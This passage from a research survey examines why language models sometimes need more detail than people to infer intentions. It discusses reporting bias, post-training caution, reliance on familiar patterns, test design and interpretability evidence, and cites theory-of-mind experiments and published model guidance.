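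The systems behind this average have different problems. Mem0 recorded a preference in 83% of cases after explicit agreement but only 22% after implicit agreement. LangMem recorded one in 79% of cases after implicit agreement and 77% when the user hadn't taken up the suggestion, so it barely distinguished between those two situations. Implicit agreement may only cover the task at hand, so failing to record a lasting preference isn't always a mistake. But a model that later relies on these records may be unable to tell what the user agreed to, however well it reasons.

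### Judging why somebody is asking

An assistant sometimes has to decide whether a request is meant to cause harm. For example, a user who says she is a nurse may ask for medical information that could also be used to hurt someone. A colleague on the ward would know whether she works there, but the assistant has only her statement.

Suppose that one in a hundred people who ask a particular question intend harm. If they are as likely as everyone else to say they are nurses, the statement leaves the figure at one in a hundred. If people with good intentions are ten times as likely to say it, the figure drops to about one in a thousand. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, a commentary on Anthropic's guidance for its models, argues that the first case becomes more realistic over time, because people learn which statements get them an answer. On this view, the assistant should give such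 a statement much weight only when hard-to-fake evidence supports it.

The experiments described so far don't show how people would judge the same requests. Wu and Shi found that models saw less intent to harm than people did in a story about a doctor who reports fraud, but judging a character is different from deciding whether to help a stranger. A direct comparison would give people and models identical requests, with and without details about who is asking and why. Each would estimate how likely the person is to mean harm and decide whether to help. Both answers are needed because a model that refuses more often than people may rate harmful intent as more likely, or may make the same estimate but treat the possible harm as more serious.

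Anthropic and OpenAI both address missing context in their published guidance. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith list limited knowledge of the context among the main reasons a model may be unsafe or less useful than it should be, and give it as a reason for people to keep the ability to correct models. But they don't want Claude to refuse whenever it is in doubt. They define helpfulness as serving people's deeper interests and intentions rather than following instructions naively. They generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, except where mistakes would be severe enough that predictable behaviour matters more.

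OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", which explains how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what people intend and prefer. The revised guidance also tells models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

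These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude doesn't always behave that way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one and argues that many of its new examples have answers that are too obvious. Such examples give a model little help with a case like the nurse's, where an honest person and a dishonest one could send the same message.

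## Competing explanations of the difference

Some models have needed more detail than people in some experiments, and researchers disagree about why. Text may leave out what readers already know, or post-training may make models reluctant to guess. Models may depend on familiar stories and phrases. People may settle on an interpretation sooner because daily life forces them to act, or the tests may be unfair to models. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they imply different results when a researcher adds detail to a story.

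### What writers leave out

Novelists seldom explain that people like fresh air when they are hot, because readers already know it. Such facts therefore appear in a model's training text less often than they hold in life, and the model may give too low a prior to explanations that depend on them. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

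*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured reporting bias in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". Gordon and Van Durme argue that writers leave out what their readers already know and prefer what will interest them. They expect text to rarely state, for example, that people do and say things for reasons, such as to get food or avoid suffering. Inferring any intention depends on that assumption.

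*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) adds that text shows which words somebody chose, but not which ones they rejected, why they rejected them, or whether the listener understood. Text also tends to follow one main character, and GPT-3 scored 5 to 15 percentage points higher on questions about the main character than on questions about anyone else. For example, when told that Aubrey earned extra money by babysitting Tracey's children, GPT-3 predicted that Tracey would want to save up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might want. The paper offers these causes as speculation. Today's models also train on conversations and on people's ratings of replies, which supply some of the missing feedback.

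If reporting bias is the cause, stating an ordinary fact should help models more than people, who already know it. Stating a surprising fact, for example that the guest has just come out of a sauna, should help both about equally.

The clearest evidence that omissions in training text lead to weak skills comes from models trained on captioned pictures. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in one huge collection describe where one object is relative to another, and 0.2% mention what happened before or after. Models trained on that collection did little better than guessing on questions about either, and larger models or more captions of the same kind didn't help.

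The researchers then had people caption 100 photographs. Under standard instructions, 2 of the captions said that something was absent and 2 mentioned an earlier or later event. When the instructions asked for these details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Captions written this way might make better training data, but the researchers had the resources for only a small test of that idea. They gave one model extra training with many counting examples, and its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary training. These experiments don't concern intentions, but writers also leave out motives.

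Other results suggest that models can recover much of what text omits. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that people mention an object's colour less often when it has only one typical colour. Small models such as GPT-2 exaggerate this bias, but Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues concluded in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) that very large ones can overcome some forms of it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), however, describes earlier models as overcoming the bias only to some extent. Models can recover omitted information because writers leave traces of what they take for granted. In one of Gordon and Van Durme's examples, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break.

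Two results from earlier sections count against reporting bias as the main cause. The models that misread exaggerated prices had nearly the same priors as people, so their priors did not cause the errors. And if models simply reproduced the frequencies in text, they would rate murder as more common than hugs and attribute harmful intent too readily. But the Claude models that Wu and Shi tested attributed less intent to harm than people did, though post-training may have outweighed the bias in that case. The reporting-bias explanation would be wrong if models gave ordinary, unstated motives the same priors as people and still needed more detail to recognise them.

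### Training not to overstate

Developers train models to avoid false statements, which may lead a model to withhold any inference that the text doesn't confirm. It would therefore need more evidence than people do before committing to an answer. If so, it has already identified the most likely interpretation, and added detail mostly affects whether the model states it. Asking which interpretation is more likely should then remove most of the gap between models and people, as it did for GPT-4 on the original faux pas stories.

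The natural test is to compare one model's scores before and after post-training. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report such scores in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, although they collected them for another purpose. Their stories involve misleading labels and moved objects, and in some versions the character knows the truth. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
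|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.7 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 | 38.3 |

Three of the models improved, two got worse and one barely changed, so post-training has no single effect on performance on these stories. Llama 3 8B's overall score changed little, but its accuracy rose from 48% to 68% when the character had missed an object being moved and fell from 73% to 47% when somebody had told the character about the move. The model seems to have become more likely to assume a false belief, whether or not the character had one. Qwen2.5 may have lost so many points because it declined to answer, but the scores don't distinguish refusals from wrong guesses.

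Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the opposite idea, that post-training should improve social inference because it rewards a model for cooperating with the person it is talking to. Versions trained to follow instructions did better overall than versions trained only to predict text, but the gains were uneven. In the OLMo 2 family, post-training helped the smaller models with false beliefs but made the largest model less accurate when the character had seen the object move.

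Neither result measures the commitment threshold. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the probabilities of two locations, so a model had no way to abstain. Testing the threshold would require giving a model, both before and after post-training, a series of increasingly detailed stories and the option of answering "not enough information". If both versions committed at the same level of detail, post-training could not be the reason for the caution. The post-training explanation also has to account for the post-trained models of 2025 that settled ambiguous questions about dates and debts too quickly.

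### Familiar stories and wordings

A model that relies on familiar patterns could recognise a common hint but need an extra cue to recognise a rare one. For example, a guest who says "It's a bit hot in here" beside a closed window is using a common hint to ask for it to be opened. A guest who says the candles are starting to droop may want the same thing, but far fewer texts contain that hint.

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, develop a general version of this idea. They argue that a model extrapolates from patterns in its training text, which they call priors, and that the prompt directs it to the relevant ones. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12, because the examples direct it to add the two numbers and then add one. A model trained only to predict text needs such examples, but after post-training, instructions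 alone can be enough.

On this account, models do more than repeat what they have read. After seeing one definition of "winking at pringles", an invented phrase for indulging in frivolity, models could interpret new uses of it. But Bonial and colleagues expect models to answer unreliably when a task requires them to apply knowledge and the relevant patterns in their training are weak or ambiguous. They say their account would be incomplete if a model still succeeded after a change in context explicitly ruled out the patterns from its training.

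Their social evidence is old. They cite a faux pas test on which the best models, from the Flan-T5 family, scored 0.4, compared with 0.82 for children aged nine to eleven. The newer reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested handled most alterations of the false-belief story, but not those that required picturing the room. If models do extrapolate, they evidently extrapolate further than they did a few years ago.

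Kouwenhoven and colleagues provide stronger evidence that patterns matter, because they could search OLMo 2's training text, which is public. They found none of their test stories there, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Even so, larger models did better at stories in which a character misses a change and worse at stories in which the character sees it. The training text contains many stories of the first kind, and a larger model may learn their standard plot so well that it applies it where it doesn't fit. People also found the second kind slightly harder, but the difference was much larger for models.

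Extra training on social stories can strengthen a model's reliance on statistical patterns. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), Sarangi and Salam rewarded small models for correct answers to several collections of theory-of-mind questions. The models learned statistical patterns in these questions, so they improved on similar ones but not on collections with different characteristics. With prolonged training, their scores on those other collections sometimes fell.

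Another team had reported accuracy above 90% after similar training, whether the models learned from rewards or from model answers. According to *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), the studies disagree largely because the earlier study's tests let models succeed through shortcuts. Hu and colleagues make a similar point with a robot that touches its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. It would pass a classic mirror test of self-recognition in animals without recognising itself.

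If models depend on familiar patterns, a familiar phrase should help them even when it adds little information, and the same information in unusual words should help less. When GPT-4 misjudged the transparent container, telling it that anyone could see inside made no difference, but telling it that Anna recognised the contents helped greatly. This result is consistent with dependence on familiar patterns, but also with an inability to infer that Anna would recognise what she could see.

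A cleaner test would use pairs of hints that people find equally clear, one common in the training text and one rare. If models needed no more detail for the rare hint, that would count against the explanation. People would need to take the same test because they also rely on familiar plots, as those who failed half of the altered false-belief stories showed.

### Having to act

People may learn to settle for the most likely explanation of what someone wants because they have to act without proof throughout the day. If a host suspects that a guest wants the window open, waiting for proof leaves the guest uncomfortable, while opening it unnecessarily does little harm. A model answering a question about a story, by contrast, loses nothing by replying that the story doesn't include that information.

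When delay does harm, giving no answer is worse, so it makes sense to commit to an answer with less confidence. Someone who loses more by waiting should therefore commit with less detail than someone who can wait, even if both have the same beliefs.

A broader version of this explanation concerns how people learn to infer intentions. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, report the view that people develop basic mental skills by pursuing goals in a physical and social world, while models learn passively from text. Their survey lists the lack of a body as one reason models struggle with theory of mind, but it takes this claim from other work and doesn't test it.

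The two versions need different tests. If judging what others will do required a body or a life among other people, GPT-5 should have done badly in the games that Sohail and colleagues used. It had to play the games itself rather than read about somebody else, and it matched people in one and beat them in the other. This is good evidence against the strong claim that social inference requires a body, at least for short games with clear rules. These games reveal little about delay, because GPT-5 had no time limit and could not exchange its points for anything.

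*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) is more relevant to the question of when to stop gathering information. Fifty people played a graphical game in person, and models played a text version with matching instructions. Models that reasoned at length drew conclusions from the evidence as well as people or better, but were not as good at sampling it. A model can therefore be good at using what it has been told and still be poor at judging what else it needs. The task didn't involve other people's intentions, so the result supports the argument only indirectly.

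The faux pas experiment complicates the argument that people commit to an explanation early because delay has disadvantages. Participants sat at a keyboard and read about Amanda and Michael with nothing at stake, yet more than 90% still chose an explanation when Amanda's remark gave no real evidence either way. Waiting can't have put them at a disadvantage at that moment, so the argument has to assume that they were following a habit from everyday life. Researchers could test the argument by penalizing both people and models for each extra sentence of the story they ask to see, and varying the penalty. If a higher penalty made neither group commit sooner, the disadvantages of delay would be a poor explanation of the difference between them.

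### Unfair comparisons

The tests may also explain part of the difference. People and models often answer the same questions under different conditions, and an answer key may count a sensible reply as an error. If the tests explained all of it, models would need no more detail than people once both groups had the same instructions, time and options.

In 2024, one team reported that models lagged behind people in understanding what it called minimally complex statements. Supantho Rakshit, Adele Goldberg and colleagues re-examined that comparison in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026). They found that models did as well as people or better, and that the earlier work had overestimated people and underestimated models.

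In an earlier version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), people who couldn't reread a statement answered 73% of the questions correctly. Falcon-180B-Chat, an open model from 2023, scored 76%, GPT-4 scored 81% and OpenAI's o1 made no mistakes. It is debatable whether preventing rereading makes the comparison fairer. A model can refer back to the whole text while it answers, so letting people reread seems closer to the model's situation, while preventing it is closer to ordinary listening. The 73% mostly shows how much changing one condition can move a human baseline. People couldn't beat o1's perfect score whether or not they could reread.

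Scoring also affected the models' results. When Rakshit and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-70B gave to possible answers, its accuracy was close to perfect. Both people and the weaker models had most trouble with questions that invite a reasonable inference. In an invented example, someone reads that Ann hugged Ben and answers that Ben hugged Ann, which is likely but not stated. Marking this answer wrong penalises a readiness to go beyond the text, which the faux pas test rewards.

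The puzzle statements test comprehension rather than judgements of intention, but social tests have the same problems. *DRInQ* kept only questions on which people agreed, which guarantees a high human score. The comparison between GPT-4 and people on nested beliefs used the majority's answer instead of the typical person's. Other tests favoured the models. In one experiment people had 18 seconds to read a story, and in another they had to remember earlier rounds, while the models had neither restriction.

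Hu and colleagues describe other problems that can make the gap between models and people look larger or smaller than it is. Altered stories may require general reasoning as well as theory of mind, so a failure doesn't show which one the model lacks. Companies can also use published test questions to update their models, which raises scores and makes the gap look smaller even if the models still work the same way.

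Unfair conditions can't account for every difference. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 23 points lower than people on short stories such as the one about Mark and his dog, even though both chose between the same two answers. In Bujka and colleagues' experiment, removing helpful clues hurt the performance of three smaller models but not of people. We would expect this pattern if some models do need more detail, though not all of the stories were about people.

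### Evidence from inside the models

Examining a model's internals might show which of these explanations is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer whether it failed to make an inference or made it and didn't use it. Wu, Guo and colleagues looked for the parameters that matter most to theory of mind in small open models. They estimated how strongly each parameter affected a model's errors on false-belief stories, excluded those that also mattered for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the remaining influential ones with average values.

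Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters, about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, lowered scores considerably. The score of Llama 3 8B before post-training fell from 61.7% to 49.0%. Changing parameters at random had no such effect.

The sensitive parameters are closely tied to how a model tracks word positions. Most of the models use rotary position embedding, which rotates the numbers representing a word by an amount that depends on the word's position. The difference between two words' rotations reflects how far apart they are, which helps determine which earlier words the model draws on. The changes disrupted this process. The models also became worse at repeating a passage back, and most did worse on a broad test of knowledge. Jamba 1.5 Mini, which doesn't use rotary position embedding, scored slightly higher after the change.

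So to pass false-belief tests, these models seem to need a general ability to locate information in a text, since a reader who confuses the order of events can't tell whether Maxi left before or after his mother moved the chocolate. But the result doesn't show that the parameters store theory of mind, because damage to anything a task depends on will lower the score, and here the damage also affected tasks that have nothing to do with minds.

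The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers tried about 25 amounts of change for each model and reported the one that did the most harm. Even so, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5 7B's score fell only from 38.3% to 38.1%. The post-trained version of Llama 3 8B improved from 87.5% to 96% on false beliefs about misleading labels, but its accuracy fell from 41% to 17% when the character had opened the container. The change made it answer from the label more often, whether or not the character had seen inside.

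The experiment doesn't favour any of the five explanations, because it didn't vary the amount of detail in the stories or include human participants. Work that traces a particular inference comes closer to doing so. Kouwenhoven and colleagues both added the internal effect of "thinks" to OLMo 2 and subtracted it. Subtracting it made the model more accurate when the passage said "thinks" and the character had watched the move. This shows that an internal response to wording can cause errors, which supports the explanation based on familiar patterns, at least for one small model. They caution that some models may detect this kind of interference, with unknown effects on their answers.

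Classifiers like those that recovered a sender's unstated wish from a model's activity could help separate the explanations. Researchers could run them on each version of a story as they add detail. If the activity already indicated a request in the least detailed version, while the model answered "not enough information", caution would be the more likely cause. If the activity changed only when the model's answer did, the cause would more likely be a low prior or a misreading of the evidence.

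A classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers would have to alter the model's internal activity and check whether its answer changes. Even then, the result would not show how people reach the same answer.
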